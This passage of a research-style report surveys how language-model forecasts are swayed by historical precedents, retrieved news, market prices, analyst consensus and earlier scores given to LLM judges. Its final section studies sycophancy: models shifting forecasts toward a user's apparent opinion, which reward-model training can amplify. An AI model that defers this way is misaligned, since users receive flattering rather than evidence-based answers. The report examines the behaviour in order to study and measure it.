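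They do show that a small detail in a prompt can change which knowledge a model uses, and an economist's biography could do the same. Someone could combine the two designs by giving the experienced and young roles the 2021 data under a date of 2030. The prompt would have to omit the pandemic, because mentioning it would identify the year. If the gap stayed near 1.45 points, leaked knowledge would be a less likely explanation.

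### What made the precedent relevant

The 1970s plausibly share causes with the 2021 inflation surge, whereas the Titanic has no such connection to a ferry route. In both periods, disrupted supply and rising energy prices coincided with policies that supported spending, a combination that can raise prices. A relevant precedent needs a shared cause like this, with signs that a forecaster can see before the outcome is known. The forecaster should also look for differences that could stop the cause from having the same effect, and apply the rule for choosing the precedent to the whole record, including times when the same signs preceded a different outcome.

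The 1970s meet the first two conditions reasonably well, but hindsight helped with the others. Stevanović used the 1970s for a forecast in May 2021 and recalls that it was far above any other available then, but monthly inflation had risen sharply by that time. The version in the paper dates from 2026, and its result depends on which part of the 1970s it uses. Errors from forecasts starting between September 1977 and April 1979 give a forecast of 6% to 8% for 2021. Errors from 1974–75 give a negative forecast, because a recession was bringing inflation down at the time. Averaging over every starting month from 1973 to 1980 gives 5.00%. This average is a fairer estimate of how much the 1970s could have helped a forecaster who didn't know which months to pick, and it still closes over 40% of the gap between the unadjusted forecast and the outcome.

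Stevanović also used the first oil shock to forecast 1979, when inflation averaged 12.45%. The unadjusted model gave 8.00%. The intercept correction was much closer, at 12.92%, but the oil weighting gave 7.71%, worse than no adjustment, because oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978.

Economists in 2021 disagreed about which precedent fit, and even about whether to expect high inflation. Econbrowser's *Inflation Prospects* lists Summers, Blanchard and Landau among those who warned of it, and notes that others disagreed. At the White House, Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi (2021), in *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode*, compared the shortages and rebounding demand with earlier periods of high inflation. They concluded that the closest parallel was the boom after the Second World War, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *CEA on Inflation Today and WWII* (2021).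 That boom also shared a cause with the 2021 surge, since wartime shortages had left families waiting to buy cars and other goods. It suggested that high inflation would last about two years rather than most of a decade. US inflation peaked in mid-2022 and had fallen to about 3% a year later, so the postwar boom was arguably the better guide to how long the surge would last.

### When the same comparison would have misled

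In August 2008, the latest inflation figure was 5.5%, while the Federal Reserve's interest rate was only 2%. Oil had reached a record price the month before. By these measures, the summer of 2008 looked more like the 1970s than December 2020 did, when inflation was only about 1.4%. According to History News Network's *The Real Political Danger of Inflation*, the price rises of 2008 were concentrated in petroleum products and food, and Lehman Brothers failed a few months later. Demand collapsed, oil prices fell, and by July 2009 consumer prices were about 2% lower than a year earlier.

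Stevanović rejects 2008 as a parallel for 2021 because demand contracted and inflation fell. That is true, but it was much easier to see afterwards. A careful forecaster in August 2008 would have noticed the falling house prices and the trouble at the banks, and might have given the 1970s less weight. A forecaster who matched only oil prices, inflation and interest rates would have made a large error. Even a forecast near the long-run average was more than 5 points too high, and adding the 3.3 points from the intercept correction would have increased the error.

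A forecaster who can't tell whether the precedent will apply can give it partial weight. At the end of 2020, averaging the unadjusted 3.52% with the 1970s-based 6.83% would have given 5.2%, cutting the error from 3.4 points to 1.8. The same weighting in August 2008 would have added about 1.7 points of error. The right weight depends on how often supply shocks lead to sustained inflation, and the United States has had too few such shocks since 1960 to give a reliable base rate.

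## Retrieved news in forecasting systems

Stevanović picked the 1970s as a precedent and gave reasons for the choice. In many forecasting systems, a search engine makes that selection. In retrieval-augmented forecasting, a search system adds news or other documents to the prompt before the model makes its forecast. The news can include events from after the model's training ended.

### From question to forecast

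Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, described one of the first systems to come close to human forecasters. It uses GPT-4 and works in six steps:

1. The model writes search queries. Some come straight from the question, and others come from sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries look for polls, while the sub-questions also cover campaign finances and the economy.
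2. News services return articles published between the day the question opened and the date of the forecast. This limit lets researchers test the system on past questions without showing it the outcome.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low ratings. Halawi and colleagues added this step to keep irrelevant articles from misleading the forecaster.
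4. GPT-3.5 summarises the remaining articles, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the prompt.
5. GPT-4 restates the question, argues for each answer, weighs the arguments and makes a first forecast. It then checks whether that forecast is overconfident and considers historical base rates.
6. The system combines six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version trained on reasoning that had beaten the human crowd. It uses a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

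An article about an unrelated event can still reach the forecaster if its opening looks relevant. A summary could also make a rumour sound like a fact by leaving out a word such as "reportedly".

### What search adds to accuracy

Halawi and colleagues tested the system on 914 questions from Metaculus and four other forecasting platforms. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. Adding news improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186, and adding the specially trained version improved it to 0.179. News accounted for about three-quarters of the total improvement. The combined forecast of the platforms' users scored 0.149.

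On practice questions, the system did better when it found more relevant articles. That doesn't prove the extra articles helped, because heavily covered events may be easier to forecast. Results on the test questions suggest that they are. On those with at least five relevant articles, the system's score improved from 0.179 to 0.175, but the human crowd's score also improved, from 0.149 to 0.142, even though the crowd didn't use the system's articles.

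How a system searches makes a large difference. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents research each question separately. Each agent reads its first results before deciding what to search for next. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the ten, searches again to settle them, and replaces their average only if it is confident in its own forecast. A final formula moves the forecast away from 50%, because models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

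Alur and colleagues measured how search affected forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, before applying the supervisor and the final formula.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Weaker search service, queries fixed in advance | 0.1217 |
| Weaker search service, agents choose each query | 0.1182 |
| Better search service, queries fixed in advance | 0.1174 |
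| Better search service, agents choose each query | 0.1140 |

The weakest search method was barely better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search. On ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the prompt did not include the market price.

Search can also leak the outcome. An agent forecasting Alphabet's share price might search for an analysis of the company and find a later article that gives the price. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they removed every response that their checking software flagged, the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

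Another test, in August 2025, used markets that were still open, so no such leak was possible. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Without search, it did worse than a forecaster that always answers 50%, so its forecasts were often confidently wrong. All 64 closed within eleven days of the test's start, and recent news probably matters more for such short questions than for ones that take a year to resolve.

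### The best systems of 2026 and human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and combines several models' forecasts.

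The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It also argues that superforecasters are better at resisting salient news, citing forecasts about the Federal Reserve that they barely changed and that turned out to be right.

Metaculus tournaments avoid the old human data, because people and bots forecast the same new questions. A score of 0 means a team of the top ten bots did as well as a team of ten professional forecasters, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant, although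 four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Cassi's system and the winning bot in Metaculus's spring tournament both search for news, so a system can use retrieval and still make excellent forecasts. However, their overall scores don't measure how often an irrelevant article shifts a forecast.

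### News that helps and news that hurts

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) compared models' answers with and without news on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The questions dated from January to July 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) first answered from only the question and its date, then answered again with up to ten news snippets added to the end of the prompt.

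Karkar and Chopra found the snippets by entering the question's text into a search engine. They removed articles published after the question's date but did not describe a filter for relevance. The table gives the share of questions that the models answered correctly.

| Category | Four-model average, no news | Four-model average, with news | Largest change for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | DeepSeek-R1, 68% to 40% |
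| Finance | 47% | 59% | GPT-4.1, 40% to 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | GPT-4.1, 88% to 76% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | GPT-5, 64% to 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | DeepSeek-R1, 48% to 64% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | Claude, 68% to 52%; DeepSeek-R1, 64% to 48% |

Across all six categories, average accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. GPT-5 was the only model that improved overall, from 62.7% to 66.0%.

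One model's result in one category is very uncertain, because each of the 25 questions counts for four percentage points. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 10 points, so its 95% interval extends about 20 points in each direction. Asking the same questions twice makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how many answers changed.

GPT-4.1 went from 10 correct answers in finance to 17 with the news, but the paper doesn't report how many answers the news corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected seven and spoiled none, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about 1.6% of the time. If it corrected nine and spoiled two, chance would do so 6.5% of the time. One or two large swings are also less surprising among 24 combinations of model and category than they would be alone. The four models don't provide four independent tests of a category,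 since they all answered the same 25 questions with the same snippets.

Accuracy is safer to use here than the paper's Brier scores, some of which can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its yes-or-no answers matched its probabilities, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could be no higher than 0.34. Perhaps the software sometimes treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

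### Three forecasts that got worse

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways news can mislead a model and give an example of each, but they don't count how often each one happens. The probabilities below come from the models' replies.

| Question | Probability of yes, no news | Probability of yes, with news | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the S&P 500 be above 6,050 on June 13? | 34% | 54% | No |
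| Will tariffs on China exceed 150% by the end of June? | 12% | 42% | No |
| Will MATS applications open in March? | 58% | 35% | Yes |

The S&P 500 forecast is the paper's example of recency bias, or giving the latest news too much weight relative to longer-run patterns. But much of the shift was reasonable. Without news, the model didn't know the index's level two days before the deadline. It put the chance at 25–40% if the index was just below 6,000 and 50–65% if it was already there. The news reported that the index had just climbed back to 6,000, so a forecast of 54% was consistent with the model's own reasoning.

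The model's mistake was more likely in its base rate. With the news, it wrote that a rise of 0.8% in two trading days is common and gave it a 45–55% chance. Daily changes in the index have a standard deviation of roughly 1%, or about 1.4% over two days, so a rise of at least 0.8% would happen a little less than 30% of the time.

The tariff forecast is meant to show rumour overweighting, which is treating speculation as a decision. According to the paper's main text, headlines calling a rise to 150% "likely" changed the model's answer from "no" to a confident "yes". In the reply printed in the appendix, however, the model answered "no" both times, though its probability of "yes" rose by 30 points. Its reasoning mentioned reports that put the current tariff at 54%, 125% or 145%. If the tariff was already 145%, it had to rise only slightly to pass 150%, so the model had good grounds to raise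 its forecast. Thirty points may have been too many, but the reply doesn't show that a rumour caused the shift in the forecast.

The MATS forecast is the clearest error of the three and the closest to an unrelated precedent. The question was about an academic programme that had usually opened applications around March, and the model recognised this when it was given no news. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a trade fair held in late March. The model then reasonably inferred that a trade fair in March opens applications months earlier. Karkar and Chopra call this definition drift, because the news changed what the model took the question to mean.

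The model's reply mentioned that "MATS" might refer to something else, but this raised the forecast only from 30% to 35%. The trucking show's calendar is no evidence about the academic programme, yet the final forecast was 23 points below the one made without news. The paper includes only one reply for each version, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

### Evidence that models move too little

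By contrast, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that models often changed their forecasts too little or in the wrong direction. Their test, EvolveCast, matches 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news to make 1,613 pairs.

To find news that might change a forecast, Yuan and colleagues looked for new comments by Metaculus users. They searched for articles from the week before each comment and kept the one most similar to the comment. A model then made two forecasts, once with a prompt that gave the question's opening date and once with a prompt that gave the article's date and a news snippet.

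The researchers compared changes in the model's forecast with changes in the combined forecast of Metaculus users. They chose this standard because an outcome is either 0 or 1, while the evidence at the time may justify a forecast of 60%. If the crowd's forecast rises 15 points and the model's rises 5, the model has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, made forecasts that moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed still when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing among up, down and still at random would give 33%. The models did better when the prompt asked only for the direction. Agreement for a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 34% to 49%, so it could sometimes identify the right direction from the news without moving its probability that way.

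The models also showed signs of over-reaction. When asked for a direction, the two larger reasoning models answered "still" too often, but the smallest often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or not at all. When the models were given every headline since the question opened, instead of only the latest, the larger two agreed with the crowd less often (down from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%) and more often changed their forecasts when the crowd hadn't.

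Part of the under-reaction may come from the design:

- The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which can hide changes of a few percentage points.
- The crowd's forecast reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw one snippet. The test with every headline partly answers this objection, since the extra news didn't help the larger models.
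- Yuan and colleagues rescaled the crowd's probabilities, so that a rise from 50% to 80% counts as about 16 points. Their measures of how far the models fell short therefore aren't in ordinary percentage points.

The crowd isn't a perfect standard either. If it over-reacts to a headline, a model that rightly stays still will look too cautious.

### Over-reaction and under-reaction in the same model

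The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different standards. Their methods also favoured different findings. Karkar and Chopra's examples of error are cases where, by their account, news turned a right answer into a wrong one. That can only happen when a model changes its forecast, so their examples could not include a model ignoring important news.

The same model can also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose its forecast starts at 20% and it reads either a vague headline or an official announcement. The headline is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, and the announcement is 6 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by these numbers gives correct forecasts of 23% after the headline and 60% after the announcement. A model that treats both as evidence of medium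 strength, with a multiplier of 2.5, will answer 38% each time, which is 15 points too high after the headline and 22 points too low after the announcement.

On average, this model shifts its forecast by 18 points when it should shift it by about 22. Measuring only the average would show slight under-reaction, while collecting examples of misleading headlines would show over-reaction. The underlying problem is that the model responds equally to weak and strong evidence.

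Some evidence suggests that larger models under-react too. Halawi and colleagues found that, on practice questions, their system beat the human crowd at early dates but fell behind as the outcome approached. They suggest that it kept hedging while the evidence became more decisive. Alur and colleagues likewise report that models often answer about 60% when 85% would be right. A model that hedges this way can still make a large error like the one about MATS.

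### How search finds the wrong precedent

A search engine can put an unrelated precedent into the prompt when nobody asked for one. Some engines rank articles by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Others convert the query and each article into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for the closest match. Both methods measure how similar two texts are in topic, but articles about a precedent with similar causes may use different words.

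For the ferry route, a search for "new ferry" and "maiden voyage" could easily return articles about the Titanic. A better precedent might be a rural bus service that closed when its subsidy ended, but a report about it might mention neither ferries nor islands. Famous events also have far more articles about them. If a search finds 200 articles about a shipwreck and two about the bus service, only ten of the shipwreck articles have to rank above both bus articles to keep them out of the top ten results.

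Date limits don't keep old events out of the prompt, because recent articles often mention them. For example, a system that retrieved the newspaper articles comparing the Iran talks to Munich and Versailles would add both precedents to the prompt, along with whatever lesson the journalists drew from them. Journalists may choose a comparison because readers will recognise it, so such precedents can be loaded examples even when the rest of the article is relevant.

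In the MATS forecast, a better-known match displaced the right one. Such cases are rarely documented, and nobody seems to have measured how common they are. A small check in EvolveCast gives a rough idea of how often search returns irrelevant articles of any kind. Yuan and colleagues read 20 of their question-and-news pairs and judged 90% of the articles directly relevant. With so few pairs, the true share of less relevant articles could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

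More information about the question can prevent some mismatches. Karkar and Chopra's prompt contained only the question and its date, so nothing in it explained what "MATS" stood for. Halawi and colleagues' system and Metaculus's own bots also receive the question's background and the rules for deciding the outcome.

Letting an agent choose its own searches could improve or worsen its forecasts. An agent that reads an irrelevant article about a trucking show might realise its mistake and search again, or it might keep researching the show, for example by looking up when exhibitors can apply. Alur and colleagues found that separate runs on the same question often disagreed, sometimes because an agent had missed an important fact or relied on the wrong base rate. Averaging ten runs reduces the effect of one agent's mistake, but it helps little if all ten find the same misleading articles.

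## A market price, a consensus or an earlier score in the prompt

Some numbers in a prompt are themselves forecasts. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if the new ferry route closes within a year. A price of 25 cents implies that traders collectively put the probability of closure at about 25%. Unlike a random number, this price reflects what people with money at stake know about the route, which is a good reason for a model that would otherwise answer 15% to raise its forecast. How much the forecast should rise depends on how accurate such prices usually are and on whether the model has information the traders lack.

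### How closely models follow a market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events traded on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Each prompt contained recent news and the latest contract prices. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. Most models' forecasts stayed close to the price. Of the five models the paper highlights, GPT-5 had the best Brier score, at 0.184, and the others scored between 0.189 and 0.219. Using the price itself as the forecast scored 0.187. A model could have matched that by copying the price from its prompt, so a score near 0.187 is little evidence of forecasting skill.

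Yang and colleagues also removed the news, the prices or both on a sample of 100 events. Forecasts made with prices alone were, on average, only slightly less accurate than those made with prices and news, and forecasts made with neither were the least accurate.

Some models became less likely to give extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a forecast near 100%, even when the market price was that high, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so more readily. If the right probability is 98%, answering 90% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.020 to 0.026. Yang and colleagues link this pattern to the news in the prompt, but their comparison covers only events that happened, where a model that lowered every forecast would show the same pattern. Making forecasts somewhat less extreme may even have helped, because all five models were better calibrated than the prices.

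Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JockeyBench*, had models forecast Japanese horse races, normally without the betting odds. When the prompt included the odds, every model tested converged on the market's probabilities. This was sensible, because the closing odds were far more accurate than any model's own forecasts.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) likewise hid the price in its main test of 150 prediction-market questions from September 2026. In a separate trading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the price and closed about half the gap between its forecast and the price. This improved its Brier score by 0.018, but copying the price would have improved it by another 0.010. The model still moved further towards the price than it did towards the reliable source's number in Jhang's experiment, where it already knew most of the answers.

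A model can also forecast worse than the market price it is given. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues found that a model with the price but no search scored 0.103, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). When the model could also search for other information, it improved on the price, scoring 0.075.

### Treating the price as a starting point

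Kim, Kwon and colleagues (*Forecasting Future Language*, 2026) tested whether instructions could help a model use a market price better. They used 856 Kalshi "mention markets", which pay out if a company says a particular word during its next earnings call, where managers discuss the quarter's results. GPT-5.1 made each forecast from information available a week before the call. Different versions of the prompt contained the previous call's transcript, up to 100 news items, the market price, or some combination.

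One version listed the price among the other material. Another used market-conditioned prompting (MCP), Kim and colleagues' term for telling the model to treat the price as its starting probability and revise it based on the text. A third method, MixMCP, averages the MCP forecast with the price, giving the price 70% of the weight.

| Forecast | Brier score | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
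| Model, no added text | 0.264 | 63.1% |
| Model with news | 0.237 | 66.2% |
| Model with transcript | 0.204 | 70.0% |
| Model with transcript and news | 0.199 | 70.1% |
| The same, with the price listed | 0.167 | 74.4% |
| MCP | 0.147 | 78.2% |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 79.8% |
| MixMCP | 0.139 | 80.3% |

Listing the price in the prompt improved the model's forecasts considerably, but they were still worse than the price alone. MCP closed most of the remaining gap. It may have helped the model weigh the evidence, or it may just have kept the forecasts closer to the price, and the scores don't show which.

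In the paper's example of MixMCP, the market price implies a probability of 45%, and the model, given the price and the text, forecasts 80%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 80% = 55.5%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the word is said | Brier score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Price, 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MCP, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| MixMCP, 55.5% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Averaging loses some of the gain when the model is right but avoids most of the loss when it is wrong. Over all 856 markets, however, MixMCP beat the price by only 0.001, with a standard error of roughly 0.001 on that difference, so chance could explain it. MixMCP also put about four more markets on the right side of 50% than the price did.

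Kim and colleagues argue that MCP is most useful when the market is unsure. In 70 cases, MCP and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%. When the price was between 50% and 70%, MCP scored better in 22 of 38 cases, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence against overruling a confident market is stronger, since the price scored better in 13 of the 14 cases where it was above 70% and MCP was below 50%.

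### Closer to the analysts, further from the outcome

A model might also reasonably follow a consensus of experts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 open-weight models the management discussion from US companies' quarterly reports and asked for the next quarter's earnings per share. The prompts also included a summary of the forecasts professional analysts had made before the report came out.

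In the direct version, the model gave its own figure. In the anchored version, it gave only an adjustment to the analysts' average and was told to keep the adjustment near zero unless the report contained strong evidence. Both versions showed the model the analysts' average, so the experiment measures the effect of having to start from it rather than the effect of seeing it.

Anchoring raised the share of model forecasts that fell between the analysts' lowest and highest forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%. It also increased the average error against the earnings that companies later reported. The consensus always lies inside the analysts' range, so in about 40% of cases the models adjusted it enough to leave that range.

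A forecast within the analysts' range can look more professional but be less accurate, because the range only measures agreement with other forecasters. Suppose analysts expect earnings of $1.00 to $1.10 per share, and the company's report then reveals a jump in orders. A model's forecast of $1.25 looks out of line, while a forecast of $1.08, adjusted from the analysts' average of $1.05, looks sound. If earnings turn out to be $1.30, the first forecast is off by 5 cents and the second by 22. The analysts in the study made their forecasts without seeing the report, so a model that used it well should sometimes have forecast outside their range.

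The loss of accuracy may be concentrated in a few cases. Wang and colleagues report that the mean absolute error rose by 10.8, apparently in dollars per share. Quarterly earnings are usually no more than a few dollars per share, so some very large errors probably account for most of the increase. Anchored forecasts beat the median analyst 1.2 percentage points more often than direct ones did, which could be chance, but they beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often. Anchoring seems to have reduced the number of highly accurate forecasts without making the typical one clearly worse.

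### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use language models to grade text, and a grading prompt may include the score from a previous round. Grading then raises the same problem as forecasting, which is how much weight to give somebody else's number. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers.

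The researchers tested three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. The third version mentioned the revision without a score. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, version and temperature setting, for a total of 192,000.

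Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, between 0.23 and 0.27 for three others, and less than 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable change. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The presence of a low score may matter more than its size. When GPT-4.1 graded one of the summaries, each extra point on the earlier score raised the new grade by 0.27 points (an anchoring index of 0.27). A warning to disregard earlier scores reduced this effect to about zero, but the grade was still 0.46 points lower than without the added material, about the same drop as before the warning. Comparing only high and low anchors would have made the warning appear to work. The score may not account for the entire drop, because the added material also included the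 attempt number and described the text as a revision.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that an older system had put in the wrong category. It corrected 48 of them without the old label, but only 25 when given the label and the other added material.

### What a second forecast adds

Averaging a forecast with a market price has the same weakness. It helps when the two make different mistakes, and a forecast that has absorbed the price repeats the price's mistakes. Let F be the forecast's Brier score, M the price's, w the weight on the forecast, and D² the mean squared difference between the two. For any set of questions:

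Brier score of the average = wF + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D²

The last term is the benefit of disagreement. If the forecast always equals the price, D² is zero and averaging changes nothing. If the forecast is less accurate than the price, giving it some weight helps only when D² is larger than F − M, the gap in their scores.

Alur and colleagues used a regression to estimate which weights on their system's forecast and the market price would minimise the Brier score. They used 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets, at five dates each. The forecast received a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and the price 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80). The forecast was less accurate than the price but still received a third of the weight, so it contained information that the price lacked.

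The formula also shows how far each study's forecasts must have differed from the price to produce the published scores.

| | Kim and colleagues (MCP) | Alur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 0.140 | 0.111 |
| Forecast alone | 0.147 | 0.126 |
| Weight on the forecast | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two | 0.139 | 0.106 |
| Typical difference from the price (D) | 12 points | 21 points |

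The MCP forecasts were closer to the market price in accuracy than those of Alur and colleagues, but adding them to the price improved accuracy by only 0.001, compared with about 0.005 in the other study. MCP instructs the model to start from the price, which probably explains some of the smaller improvement. The two studies also used different systems and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

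If a model's forecast has already moved toward the market price, it is also hard to choose the weights for averaging the two. Suppose a model would forecast 80% without the price, the price is 45%, and the model moves halfway, to 62.5%, when the price is in the prompt. Averaging with the usual 70% weight on the price then gives 50.25%. The price has counted twice, so the model's original forecast has an effective weight of 15% instead of 30%. An analyst who knew that the model had moved halfway could correct for this by doubling the weight on its forecast to 60%. But the analyst can't tell from the final forecast how far the model moved, and the distance may vary from question to question. If the model moved all the way to 45%, no choice of weights could recover its original forecast.

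This may affect how to interpret another of Alur and colleagues' regressions, on the 76 ForecastBench questions, which gave the system's forecast a weight of 0.87 and the price a weight of 0.14. The forecast's score of 0.075 matches the score from the run whose prompt included the price. If the regression used those forecasts, the price may have received little weight because the forecast already contained it. The intervals are also very wide, at 0.42 to 1.00 for the forecast and 0.00 to 0.58 for the price.

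Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same price. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the median forecast of a group of language models was about as accurate as a human crowd's, within wide margins of error. But if the models all converged on the price, as they did in JockeyBench, their median would just be that price.

Hiding the market price keeps a forecast independent of it, but the forecast still may not add anything. The models in ForecastGym's main test never saw the price, yet even a blend of their forecasts and the price that gave the price most of the weight did worse than the price alone. In the cases where the models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to the models misreading the information they had. For one album that sold 61,000 copies in its first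 week, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

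## The user's opinion, the named source and the wording

A model may infer the user's opinion from a precedent, much as it can infer traders' opinions from a market price. Someone who mentions the Titanic before asking about a ferry route seems worried about the route, even if they never say so.

Suppose the forecast then rises from 15% to 30%. The model could be responding to evidence in the text, although the Titanic paragraph has none about this route. It could also be reasonably inferring that the user may know of a problem with the route, since people seldom include a story for no reason. Or it could be deferring to the user by raising its forecast to match their apparent worry. Only deference is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, beyond what the user's evidence warrants.

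Changing the prompt could separate these causes, which can't be told apart from the forecast alone. Researchers could tell the model that software picked the paragraph at random, so that it no longer has that reason to think the user knows something. They could also remove a reason to please the user by telling the model that the user will never see the answer. Nobody appears to have tried this with precedents, but several experiments have done parts of it with openly stated opinions, which is a similar task.

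### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the language model learns to agree.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistaken user. The researchers added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers averaged higher scores on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many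 answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, so training on approval doesn't always push towards agreement.

In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. A model that agreed with the user 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time will still agree less than 3% of the time. The effect is largest where the model was already unsure, which probably includes many forecasts, although the experiment used only questions with known answers.

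### Measuring the user's influence against Bayes' rule

If an opinion is evidence, a model should sometimes move towards it, and a test that counts every such move as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this in *BASIL*. They asked models to judge the morality of actions, judge whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country, and predict how a negotiation or argument would end after seeing only part of it. Only the last task is forecasting, and the main results combine all three.

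For each case, the model estimates the probability of an outcome, then the probability of some piece of evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model ought to give once it learns the evidence. Suppose a model gives the ferry route a 15% chance of closing, and thinks the operator has a 60% chance of losing its subsidy if the route is going to close and 20% if it isn't. After learning that the subsidy has gone, it should answer:

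(0.60 × 0.15) / (0.60 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 35%

An answer of 45% would be 10 points too high by the model's own numbers. The benchmark can be scored without knowing the real outcome, but it tests only whether the model's estimates are consistent, so a model can pass with a bad forecast.

The models were given the evidence and then answered under three versions of the prompt. The first contained no opinion, the second added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, and the third replaced the name with "I". Atwell and colleagues treat the stranger's opinion as a control and the extra shift for "I" as the effect of the opinion being the user's. They measure shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The last column of the table applies each total shift to a forecast of 15%.

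| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's | Total shift | 15% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 36% |

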